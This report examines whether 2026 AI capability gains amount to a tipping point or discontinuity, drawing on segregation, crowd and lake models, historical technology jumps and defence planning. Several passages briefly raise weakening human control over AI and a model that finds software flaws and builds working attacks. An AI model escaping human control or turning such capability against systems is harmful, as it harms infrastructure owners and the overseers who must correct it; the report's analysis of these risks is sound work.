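# AI tipping points: whether accumulated capability gains amount to a discontinuity, and what follows for defence planning

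## What people claim when they say AI has reached a tipping point

In 2026, journalists, company heads and military writers started to say that AI had reached a tipping point. Strictly, a tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change drives itself and is hard to reverse. Hardly anyone used the phrase that precisely in 2026, and people did not all have the same change in mind.

In *From Data to Victory*, an article in the American military journal Joint Force Quarterly, Grossman and Goldman (2026) write that AI technologies "have reached a tipping point after decades of development". Robert Grossman directs a data science centre at the University of Chicago, and Emily Goldman is a cyber strategist at the US National Security Agency. They mean that AI is spreading widely and that armed forces and intelligence services keep finding new uses for it. Their evidence consists of cases such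 as the vision software that steers Ukrainian drones onto a target once the human pilot has handed over control, and GenAI.mil, a platform that the US Secretary of War launched in December 2025 with orders that all personnel start using it. These cases show that AI is spreading but don't identify a threshold, which the article's argument doesn't need.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos, to the public because the model was too good at breaking into software. Gordon Goldstein argued in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that a threshold in global security had been crossed. The view is his own, as the essay's publisher, the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, takes no positions. He relied mainly on Anthropic's account of its own tests, in which Mythos found thousands of "zero days",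 flaws that a program's makers do not know about and so have not fixed, the oldest dating back 27 years. Anthropic also reported that engineers with no security training could ask for an attack in the evening and have a working one by morning.

Only one of Goldstein's six reasons is about what the model can do. The other five are about consequences: ageing power and water systems that are hard to patch, a growing advantage for attackers, competition for scarce defensive help, the likely spread of the same ability to rival developers, and weakening human control. His only comparison with earlier models is one expert's remark that Mythos could chain several flaws into a single attack with more autonomy than its predecessors. Grossman and Goldman cite a finding that smaller specialised models could detect some of the same flaws, which weakens the case for a jump in finding flaws but doesn't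 address the ability to chain them.

TIME's cover story of September 2026, Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026), focuses less on the technology than on the growing alarm inside the AI industry and whether companies and governments will act on it. The resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, prompted the story. Booth (2026) reported in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* that Coxon believes the AI race is putting humanity at risk. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science (the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the alarm reaching both parties in Washington, and Reuters' *From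 hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) reported that the heads of leading laboratories were calling for a pause. These reports are good evidence that opinion moved quickly but weaker evidence about the technology, though the people who build the models presumably know things that outsiders do not.

Writers also use these terms for loss of control over AI and for shifts in public opinion. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), pointed to recent cybersecurity incidents as a preview of losing control of AI. Fortune (2026) used "inflection point" for February and March 2026, when polls first found a majority against new data centres. The business school IMD runs an "AI Safety Clock" that counts down to a tipping point into uncontrolled AI. The clock stood at 18 minutes to midnight in spring 2026, so IMD still placed the tipping point in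 the future.

### Four separate claims

Set aside the uses about public mood and about dangers to come, and four claims about AI itself remain.

One claim is that AI capability has departed from its earlier trend. Capability means what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. To support the claim, progress has to be faster, or a jump larger, than the trend predicted, because even a steady trend produces better models every few months. The most striking candidate is in mathematics. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers written by an unreleased model, on more than 370 open problems, including some of the most famous in the field. A count of theorems can't show whether this broke the trend or continued it, because that depends on what the trend predicted for that month.

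Another claim is that AI now speeds up its own development. The full form of this is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same faster. Much of the talk of a "singularity" refers to this idea, or to the broader one that AI drives change faster than people can follow. Kahn traces the term's popularity to a 1993 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and lists the executives who took it up in 2026, most of whom sell AI. Elon Musk declared in January that the singularity had begun, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed in July, and the founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors in August that they had been working on that assumption since New Year's Day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was only in the "foothills" of the singularity. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports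 that Hubinger, who has been much gloomier about where self-improvement leads, also holds that it has already arrived "in the broadest sense".

The figures behind the claim come largely from Anthropic. Goldstein reported in June, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, that the company's typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years before, and that AI wrote 80% of the company's code. However, these figures measure only code, and an engineer's contribution to progress may have grown far less than the amount of code they produce.

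Another claim is that adoption, the spread of a technology into regular use, sustains itself. This happens when each new user makes the next one more likely, perhaps because tools get cheaper or rivals fear being left behind. Kahn reports that new sign-ups to Stripe rose by 50% in a year and that incorporations through its company-formation service more than doubled. An analysis of census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute found 20% more one-person firms since 2025, with larger start-ups roughly flat, and the institute credits AI tools. This growth is fast, and AI is a plausible cause. But adoption can also grow because someone pushes it, as with the order to use GenAI.mil, and usage figures alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

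The last claim is that war has changed. In its strong form, the claim is that this change is a military revolution, in which new technology, organisation and doctrine make earlier ways of fighting obsolete. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that AI is now central to American warfighting, citing the US military's use of Claude in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, concludes that strategic air power failed yet again in that war, even with AI's help. These views can both be right, because a force may depend on AI at every step and still get the same result it would have got without it. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, sees AI-enabled command systems and cheap drones reshaping battlefields in Ukraine and the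 Middle East, but also identifies eight bottlenecks to the rapid transformation that US military leaders want.

Someone can accept some of these claims without the others, as Grossman and Goldman do. They accept that AI is spreading fast and altering the character of war, but not that its capability gains amount to a discontinuity. They point out that machines have outdone people at arithmetic for half a century and at calculus for forty years, and they call AI's progress on mathematical proofs "a continuation of a decades-long process". They think innovation is getting faster, but take no position on whether AI is now speeding up its own development. Their remark about proofs appeared in September, a month before OpenAI's 722 papers. They could perhaps still defend it, since a long process can end suddenly, but doing so would now take more argument.

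### How developers build and measure these models

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models. To make one, a developer runs enormous quantities of text through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and adjusts them until the network predicts the next piece of text well. This stage, called pre-training, takes months and requires very large computing centres. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a smaller set of chosen examples so that it does useful work, such as answering questions or writing programs. Models improve in a fairly regular way as parameters, data and computing power increase. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws, and they are one reason people expect progress to follow a trend.

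A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Since September 2024 developers have built reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. An agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out a task over many steps. A chatbot can suggest a fix for a program, whereas an agent opens the files, makes the change, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

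To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Once the best models get nearly everything right, a benchmark can no longer measure improvement, so several groups combine many benchmarks into one number. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* describes one such index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It combines ten benchmarks in four groups, with 30% of the weight on agents' work, 30% on general knowledge and the handling of long documents, and 20% each on coding and scientific reasoning. The firm changes the tests from time to time and then rescores the old models. Different weights would give a somewhat different curve, so an apparent bend in it may partly reflect the choice of weights.

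The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, puts models that took different tests on one scale. Epoch uses the whole pattern of results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is. A higher score means a more capable model, and readers can compare the gap between two models with the gap between two others, but twice the score does not mean twice the capability. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI.

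A time horizon expresses a model's capability as a length of task. A model with a time horizon of eight hours at a 50% success rate succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours. The model itself may need only minutes, and it will usually do better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones. The figure holds only for the kind of task tested, which is mostly software work, so a model with an eight-hour horizon in programming may be very poor at planning a convoy.

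As of December 2026, frontier models can do many things that only specialists could do a few years ago. They have proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics, and they find unknown flaws in heavily tested software and turn them into working attacks. They write most of the code at one of the companies that build them, and as agents they do enough office work that one person can run a business that used to need staff. They still state falsehoods in fluent prose, and what they learned in training goes out of date. Grossman and Goldman add that models do best where examples are plentiful and answers are easy to check, as in programming, and that warfare offers too little good data.

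### Why defence planners need an answer

A government that orders a warship or combat aircraft in 2026 may wait ten years or more for it and then keep it in service for another thirty, so the planners who write the specification have to make assumptions about AI in the 2040s. If they assume slow progress and AI capability jumps ahead of its trend, the ship may go to sea with the wrong crew, sensors and defences. They may also scrap equipment their successors will need if they plan for a military revolution that does not come. Drone warfare shows how much faster military technology can change. According to Grossman and Goldman, Ukraine got round Russian jamming in 2024 with software that tracks a target in the camera image, and by 2025 Russia had regained an advantage with drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed.

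They advise planners to stop racing for the most advanced model and seek what they call analytic superiority. They define it as the advantage a force gets from being able to collect and process data, build models from them and use those models in military systems, while disrupting the enemy's attempts to do the same. This doesn't require computers. In the Second World War, a simple rule for plotting a fighter's course, the "Tizzy angle", raised the rate at which British pilots intercepted German bombers to about 90% when they knew the bomber's altitude. The drone software is a similar case, because the technique had existed in more expensive systems since the 1970s and the change was that Ukraine could put it on cheap drones.

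Grossman and Goldman conclude from such cases that four things have to work together: computing infrastructure, model building, operational use, and a strategy that decides which problems deserve the effort. In armed forces, separate organisations usually handle these, and a model that works in the laboratory often never reaches a unit, even though a "good enough" model in service is more useful than a better one still in the laboratory. Grossman and Goldman therefore criticise the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 for focusing on computing power and the newest models without a strategy for gaining an advantage over a particular adversary.

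The historical cases support this for guns, radar and drones. Whether it also holds for AI depends on how much better the best model is than one that is good enough. While the gap is small, the side that deploys faster should win. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had a roughly competitive model at what was probably a fraction of American costs, which suggests that the gap can be small. But if capability has risen above its earlier trend, or if AI has begun to speed up its own development, the leader's advantage could grow until skilled deployment cannot make up for it. This would probably show first in cyber operations, because a defender gains little from promptly installing a model that misses a flaw.

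## What makes something a tipping point

The phrase "tipping point" comes from ordinary English, although social scientists are often said to have borrowed it from physics. Merriam-Webster's *The Racist Origins of 'Tipping Point'* quotes a Californian newspaper of 1894, which reported that strikers had lifted a rail car "almost to the tipping point". If the strikers let go, a leaning car drops back onto its wheels unless it has passed the angle at which its own weight pulls it over. By 1905 a Wisconsin paper was using the phrase figuratively, of a governor drunk with power.

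The phrase "tipping point" took on its social meaning in American cities in the 1950s. The political scientist Morton Grodzins wrote in "Metropolitan Segregation" (*Scientific American*, 1957) that white residents would put up with a few black neighbours but began to leave once the black share of a building or neighbourhood passed a "tip point", which varied from place to place. Property dealers, who earned more from overcrowded buildings, talked among themselves of "tipping a building". Grodzins cited research on Chicago that found no mixed neighbourhood where the change, once under way, had stopped between 1940 and 1950. He also saw that tipping depended on conditions elsewhere. Suburbs kept black families out with zoning, building rules and sometimes violence, which concentrated their demand for housing in a few districts. He thought fewer neighbourhoods would have tipped if black families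 had been free to live wherever they could afford.

### Neighbourhoods and crowds

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling supplied a mechanism for the pattern Grodzins had described. Each resident in his model has a limit on the ratio of the other group to their own. When a few newcomers from the other group arrive, the least tolerant resident leaves. If another newcomer takes the house, the ratio rises past the next resident's limit, and the process repeats. The whole neighbourhood can turn over even though most of the original residents would have accepted the mixture that set off the departures. This can happen even if nobody wants to live apart. Suppose everyone is content as long as their own group makes up at least 25% of the neighbourhood. Any mixture between 25% and 75% then lasts, but a mixture just outside that range loses its minority altogether.

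Schelling was less sure than his later readers that a neighbourhood has one tipping point. His diagrams contained several points where a cumulative process could begin, and none had to lie at the typical person's limit, because the process starts with the least tolerant residents. People at the time often put white tolerance at about 20% black residents, but Schelling had found no important break that had to occur there in *Models of Segregation* (1969), an earlier version of the work.

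Researchers disagree about how well tipping theory fits neighbourhood segregation, the case that gave the phrase "tipping point" its meaning. *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, an analysis of census data on American neighbourhoods from 1970 to 2000, found tipping-like behaviour in most cities, at minority shares ranging from 5% to 20%. Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, tested Schelling's model on census data from the same decades and found that it largely failed.

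In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter generalised the idea to any choice that depends on how many others have already made it, such as joining a strike, adopting an invention or walking out of a lecture. He defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person does. His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each value. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in. The two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot.

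If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody in the square is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. Although the two crowds are almost identical, a newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second.

Let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or less. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. When 1% are rioting, the riot grows in the first crowd because F(1%) is 2%, but stops in the second because F(1%) is 1%.

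The effect also occurs when the thresholds are less neatly arranged. Granovetter gave the 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve, then gradually widened the spread while keeping the average at 25. The final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, passed roughly 12.2. The same arithmetic could explain why a family-planning programme succeeds in one village and fails in another where people want much the same things.

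### Two stable states

Ecologists and climate scientists explain tipping points with a landscape instead of a crowd. A ball sits in one of two valleys separated by a ridge. Each valley is a stable state, because a ball that rolls a little way up the side rolls back. As conditions slowly change, the ball's valley gets shallower while the ball hardly moves. When conditions reach a critical value, the valley disappears and the ball rolls into the other one. Van Nes, Arani and colleagues (2016) point out in *What Do You Mean, ‘Tipping Point’?* that a system can also tip while its landscape stays the same, if something like a fire or a severe winter pushes the ball over the ridge.

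Shallow lakes are the textbook example. Their water can be clear, with plants covering the bottom, or murky with algae and stirred-up mud, which leave plants too little light to grow. The slowly changing condition is the amount of nutrients, especially phosphorus, that farms and sewage works release into the water. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) reports that Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost its clear state in the late 1960s, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and regained it only after phosphorus had fallen below 0.10.

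Between those two values the lake could be in either state, depending on its history. Scientists call this hysteresis, and it means that going back takes more than undoing the last step. If a little extra phosphorus had tipped the lake at 0.20, removing only that extra would have left it murky.

### Warning signs and how often they fail

If a valley grows shallower before it disappears, the change might be detectable. A ball in a shallow valley takes longer to roll back, so a system near its critical value should recover more slowly from ordinary disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. If small disturbances die away at a rate λ, recovery takes a time proportional to 1/|λ|, which grows without limit as λ approaches zero. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes the traces this should leave in a long record. Each measurement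 resembles the one before it more closely (rising autocorrelation), and the swings get wider (rising variance) because new disturbances arrive before the system has recovered from earlier ones.

Early warning signs of tipping points work well in simulations but badly in real lakes. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested them on plankton records from nine lakes. Most indicators did no better than chance, and a machine-learning model built for the purpose also performed poorly. Methods that combined several kinds of plankton did slightly better than methods that followed one. Part of the trouble is that only four of the eighteen records (two for each lake) contained a shift that met the criteria for true tipping.

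Early warning signs can be absent before a real shift or present when none is coming, and even correct signs don't show when the shift will happen. A shock that pushes a system over the ridge gives no warning, because the valley never became shallower. A system may also tip without warning when conditions change faster than it can follow. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signs although no such shift is coming. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes add that in some models recovery speeds up before the shift, the reverse of the usual sign.

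### Four tests

The neighbourhood, the crowd and the lake have enough in common to yield four tests for any claimed tipping point:

1. There is an identifiable threshold, a level of some named quantity at which the system stops returning to its old state.
2. Past the threshold a feedback takes over, so that the change continues without further pushing from outside.
3. Near the threshold, a small further push has a large effect.
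4. Reversal is difficult, so that undoing the push does not undo the change.

Not every researcher requires all four. Van Nes and colleagues require only that a feedback drive accelerating change until the system reaches a new state. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023), part of an international assessment by climate researchers, requires change that perpetuates itself beyond a threshold but allows for reversible tipping points. This report keeps the fourth test, that the change is hard to reverse, because it matters most to someone deciding whether to act now or wait. Waiting is much less risky when a change is easy to reverse. Granovetter's crowd passes the first three tests but meets the fourth only because his simple model assumes that nobody leaves.

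A change can be slow and still be a tipping point. The climate scientist Robert Kopp, quoted in Lab Manager's *Climate Tipping Points*, notes that the consequences of a climate tipping point "may take decades or centuries to play out", whereas the public expects something to happen quickly. An ice sheet, for example, can pass its threshold and then take centuries to melt.

Lake Veluwe passes the tests, with some reservations about the early data. The threshold is the phosphorus level. The feedback comes from the plants, which hold down the mud, compete with algae for nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae. As the plants die, the water gets murkier, which kills more plants. The evidence for a large effect from a small push is weaker, because Ibelings and colleagues had to estimate 1960s plant cover from counts of the birds that fed on it.

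The evidence on reversal is much better. In 1979 the authorities cut the phosphorus entering the lake by about two thirds. The algae declined promptly, but the water stayed murky because wind and bottom-feeding fish kept stirring up the mud. The whole lake didn't clear until 1996, after commercial fishing had removed much of the bream and the plants had spread back from the shallows. Ibelings and colleagues caution that field data alone can't formally prove cause and effect.

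*Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023) also challenges the textbook example in general. The study examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States and found no sign of two separate states. In five-year averages, nutrient levels explained more than 80% of the variation in chlorophyll, the pigment that shows how much algae the water holds. This is strong evidence that most shallow lakes respond to nutrients gradually. It is weaker evidence against hysteresis in Lake Veluwe, where algae also declined as phosphorus fell. The hysteresis there was in the clarity of the water, so measuring only chlorophyll could have missed it.

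Arctic summer sea ice is shrinking fast but is unlikely to reach a tipping point, according to Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks*. The Arctic has lost more than a third of its September ice since satellite records began in 1979, and a feedback clearly contributes, since dark water absorbs more sunlight than ice and the extra warmth melts more ice. But open water loses heat quickly in autumn, and thin ice thickens faster than thick ice, so the ice partly recovers after a bad summer. There is no known temperature at which the remaining summer ice would disappear by itself. The loss roughly follows the warming, and in climate models the ice returns when temperatures fall. It therefore fails all four tests, including the second, because the feedback never becomes strong enough to sustain the loss by itself. The difference between having a feedback and having one that strong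 also matters for claims that AI speeds up its own development.

### Milestones, fast trends and inflection points

A milestone is a mark that people choose on a scale. When a city's population reaches one million, that does not make the next resident more likely to come. Many AI announcements report milestones, such as a first gold medal or a first perfect score. These may be impressive, but they pass none of the tests for a tipping point unless something starts to behave differently afterwards.

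Fast trends are easy to confuse with tipping points because they often contain a feedback. A savings account grows ever more steeply because its interest earns interest, but it has done so since the first day, without crossing a threshold. Even an abrupt change need not be tipping. O'Brien and colleagues classed the shift in Lake Washington's algae as a tipping event, but the shift in its zooplankton, the tiny animals in the water, as only abrupt. Whether a system has tipped is also a separate question from whether it has made a large jump compared with its earlier trend, since either can happen without the other.

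"Inflection point", the phrase in Goldstein's title about Claude Mythos, causes a different confusion. In mathematics it is the point where a curve changes from bending upward to bending downward, or the reverse. Many things that spread through a population follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat as few people remain to join. The simplest such curve is the logistic, in which growth depends both on the share y who already have the thing and on the share who don't:

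growth per year = k × y × (1 − y)

If k is 0.4, adoption is growing at 3.6 percentage points a year when it reaches 10%, 10 points a year at 50%, and 3.6 points a year again at 90%. The curve bends upward until the halfway mark and downward after it, so growth is fastest at the inflection point and slows from there.

Most people who announce an inflection point mean that rapid growth is about to begin. On an S-shaped curve, however, the inflection point is where growth is fastest, and growth slows from then on. A steady exponential curve has no inflection point because it bends upward everywhere. It may seem to have a "knee" where it takes off, but the knee moves when someone redraws the chart with a different scale. The term would fit if progress had been levelling off and then began to accelerate, but a speaker who means this needs to show the levelling off.

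A tipping point also doesn't have to appear as a bend in a chart. In Granovetter's first crowd, one more person joins at each step, so a chart of the riot's size is a straight line from the first rioter to the hundredth. An observer has to find out why each person joined to learn that the riot is self-reinforcing.

### Recognising a tipping point in advance

Schelling thought that even recognising tipping as it happens requires knowing what it would look like, given people's motives and decision rules. Granovetter's two crowds, for example, look the same until the first window breaks, and only someone who knew every threshold could have told them apart. Chance makes this harder. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 form at random from a city whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99%, just over half of them will produce one rioter or none. An observer who had seen a few such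 crowds disperse might wrongly conclude that the city was calm.

Understanding the mechanism can narrow the estimate of where a tipping point lies. Biologists know a good deal about how heat kills coral, and Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies* puts the threshold for warm-water reefs between 1 and 1.5°C of global warming, with a central estimate of 1.2°C. Warming is now about 1.35°C, so the reefs have probably passed their tipping point, but the range is too wide to say when. For lakes and neighbourhoods, researchers can also compare many similar cases, some of which have already tipped. There is only one history of AI, so researchers have no similar cases to compare it with.

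Difficulty of reversal is the hardest of the tests to apply in advance, because the direct way to find out is to try to reverse the change, as the Dutch did with their lake. Researchers can look for a feedback loop and measure whether it is getting stronger long before it becomes dominant. They can sometimes estimate a threshold, at least as a range.

Where people are part of the system, their predictions can also change the outcome. Schelling described Russell Woods, a neighbourhood of about 700 houses, where the sale of a third house to a black family convinced everyone that the area would become mixed. Within about three years, more than half the residents were black. White residents who expected the change and feared a financial loss had a reason to leave early, and each departure made the change seem more likely to those who remained. Governments and companies that believe AI has tipped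 may behave similarly, spending heavily for fear of being left behind and so giving their rivals a reason to do the same.

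## How a discontinuity is defined and measured

A discontinuity occurs when progress on some measure lands far above the level expected for that date from its earlier trend. This definition does not specify what caused the jump or whether anyone could undo it. Whether a jump qualifies depends on the choice of measure and trend, and people who disagree about AI have often chosen differently.

### Three shapes

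Suppose a measure of progress starts at level a and rises by b points a year, so that after t years it stands at y(t) = a + bt. A jump in level at year T adds a fixed amount J, and progress then continues at the old rate:

y(t) = a + bt + J, once t has passed T

In a trend break the level doesn't jump, but from year T the measure gains c points a year instead of b:

y(t) = a + bT + c(t − T), once t has passed T

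Growth that keeps accelerating has no single date at which anything changes. One common formula for it is a hyperbola, where K is a constant and S is a fixed date in the future:

y(t) = K ÷ (S − t)

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the curve climbs without limit as time approaches S, a point mathematicians call a singularity. An exponential curve instead grows by the same percentage every year. It is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so researchers can check that line for jumps and breaks.

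A jump and a trend break are hard to tell apart for the first few months. If an index has been rising 14 points a year and a new model scores 7 points above trend, that could be a one-off jump, or the index could have been rising at 28 points a year for the past six months. If it was a jump, the gap would still be 7 points two years or ten years after the change. If it was a trend break, the gap would be 28 points after two years and 140 after ten. Someone specifying a warship should therefore worry more about a modest trend break than about a modest jump.

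A discontinuity need not be a tipping point. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If it had set off a race to build ever bigger ships, it might have been a tipping point too. But its cargo holds never filled, it lost money for years, and apparently nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Conversely, Granovetter's crowd of 100 has a tipping point without a discontinuity, because the riot grows at a steady rate.

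### Measuring a jump in years

Katja Grace was reporting on a project at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term prospects of AI. The group wanted to know how often technologies had jumped in the past, as a starting point for guessing whether AI would. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, states the size of a jump as the number of years of ordinary progress it contains:

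jump in years = (observed level − level the trend predicted) ÷ earlier yearly rate

In the group's example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, so it should now stand at 610. A new invention takes it to 800. That is 190 units above the trend, or a jump of 95 years at the previous rate.

AI Impacts counts only jumps of at least ten years, and calls them moderate if they are under a hundred years and large otherwise. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point could not plausibly have continued it. The researchers judged this by eye, and most jumps did not meet this test. In 38 trends they found 88 jumps, 39 of them large, but only 14 that were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events, because one event can produce a jump in several trends.

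| Event | Measure | Jump in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
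| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Four of the ten are weapons or ways of delivering them, counting the 1919 flight, which Alcock and Brown made in a modified bomber. A jump on one of these measures could still have little military use. The Paris Gun sent shells 25 miles up, when the previous record known to the group was about one mile. But the shells were small, and the gun was only accurate enough to hit a city.

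The size of a jump also depends on how one draws the earlier trend. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. On an exponential trend, with two doublings every thousand years, the eleven or so doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken more than five thousand years. If the trend were a straight line instead, the bomb would have arrived about three million years early. The researchers found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, although their cost data were weak.

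The Great Eastern's discontinuity also shrinks when measured against an accelerating trend. The size of the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing roughly along a hyperbola, which reached infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early, rather than 400. The hyperbola fitted past ship sizes well but was useless for predicting the following decade, and an accelerating AI curve extended to a singularity could fail in the same way.

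### How rare jumps are

About a third of the trends that AI Impacts studied, 12 out of 38, contained a large and robust jump. This overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so they treat the figure as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate, quicker look at 50 technologies that found 12 big jumps. Its author guessed that about four of them would pass the stricter test, and suspected that even this was too many. Four would be 8% of the technologies, far less than a third, though a share of technologies isn't quite the same as a share of trends.

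AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can) rated the default chance of a jump as quite low, but the group had verified only about five cases when it was written. It found the arguments that AI would be an exception unconvincing, though not decisively so. After the larger study, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". Large, robust jumps made up only about 14% of all the progress in the average trend.

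The study included two measures of AI, and neither jumped even ten years ahead of its trend. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a program four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012, was also only a few years ahead of its trend, although that trend was based on just two years of competition results. If AlexNet doesn't count as a discontinuity, a development can transform a field without being one.

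The finding most relevant to AI may be that sharp changes in the rate of progress often coincide with jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends had such a change, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year until the 1987 material raised it by 140 years' worth of progress, after which it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace called the link between jumps and rate changes a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds, planners have reason to expect faster progress after a jump, rather than a return to the old rate.

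### Why fast trends hide jumps

When jumps are measured in years of progress, a fast-moving field needs a larger gain to register a discontinuity. On the index that rises 14 points a year, a model 7 points above trend is a jump of half a year. A moderate discontinuity would take 140 points, as much as the index gains in a decade. If a laboratory had released, on a single day in September 2024, everything that AI would otherwise have gained by December 2026, the release would have drawn great attention. AI Impacts would not have listed it, however, because the jump would have been only two and a quarter years.

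In a slow field, a single advance can equal many years of progress. If bridges get longer by a few feet a decade, one ambitious engineer can produce a century's worth of progress. Measuring a jump in years of progress at the old rate is therefore a good way to show how surprising it was to someone who trusted the trend, but a poor way to show how much it matters. A navy with a ten-year building programme could be badly unprepared for a two-year jump in its enemy's AI. For AI, it makes sense to also report the gap in points and compare it with how far models usually stray from the trend.

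### The mathematics count

By this standard, mathematics has had a discontinuity. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analyst's post on the forum LessWrong, ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them and checked the status of the top 100. In the six months to early December 2026, AI or people working with it resolved most of a batch of 32, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The batch includes the Riemann hypothesis, on the spacing of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November with unreleased Claude models.

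There were fewer than 32 resolutions in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, or less than one a year. By the formula, 32 in six months therefore put the count at least 33 years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts would class that as a moderate discontinuity, or as a large one if the total for 1992 to 2025 was ten or lower. The discontinuity also looks robust, because no earlier year had more than four resolutions.

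A ranking by mentions picks out problems that many mathematicians know and have failed to solve. The earlier rate of solutions on such a list is bound to be low, so any burst of solutions equals decades of progress at that rate. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, many of them obscure. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of these changed from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, though in some cases the solution was years old and someone had only just found or checked it. That is about 33 every six months, so 32 solutions in half a year would be ordinary on Bloom's list, even though it would be a break with history on djbinder's.

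The Riemann hypothesis matters far more than an average Erdős problem, so djbinder's short list of famous problems is the better one for judging whether AI can now do what the best mathematicians could not. But each problem can be solved only once, and at 32 every six months the ones still open would run out within a year, so the count cannot show whether this was a jump or a lasting trend break. The count also leaves out partial progress, so it can rise suddenly while the underlying ability improves steadily.

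Percentages describing the same AI release can differ widely depending on the denominator, as they do for OpenAI's release of October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, or roughly 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and had special cases for another 27%. The results also covered 90 (18%) of the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking in which language models compare problems two at a time for importance, based on fame, how central each problem is and what would follow from solving it.

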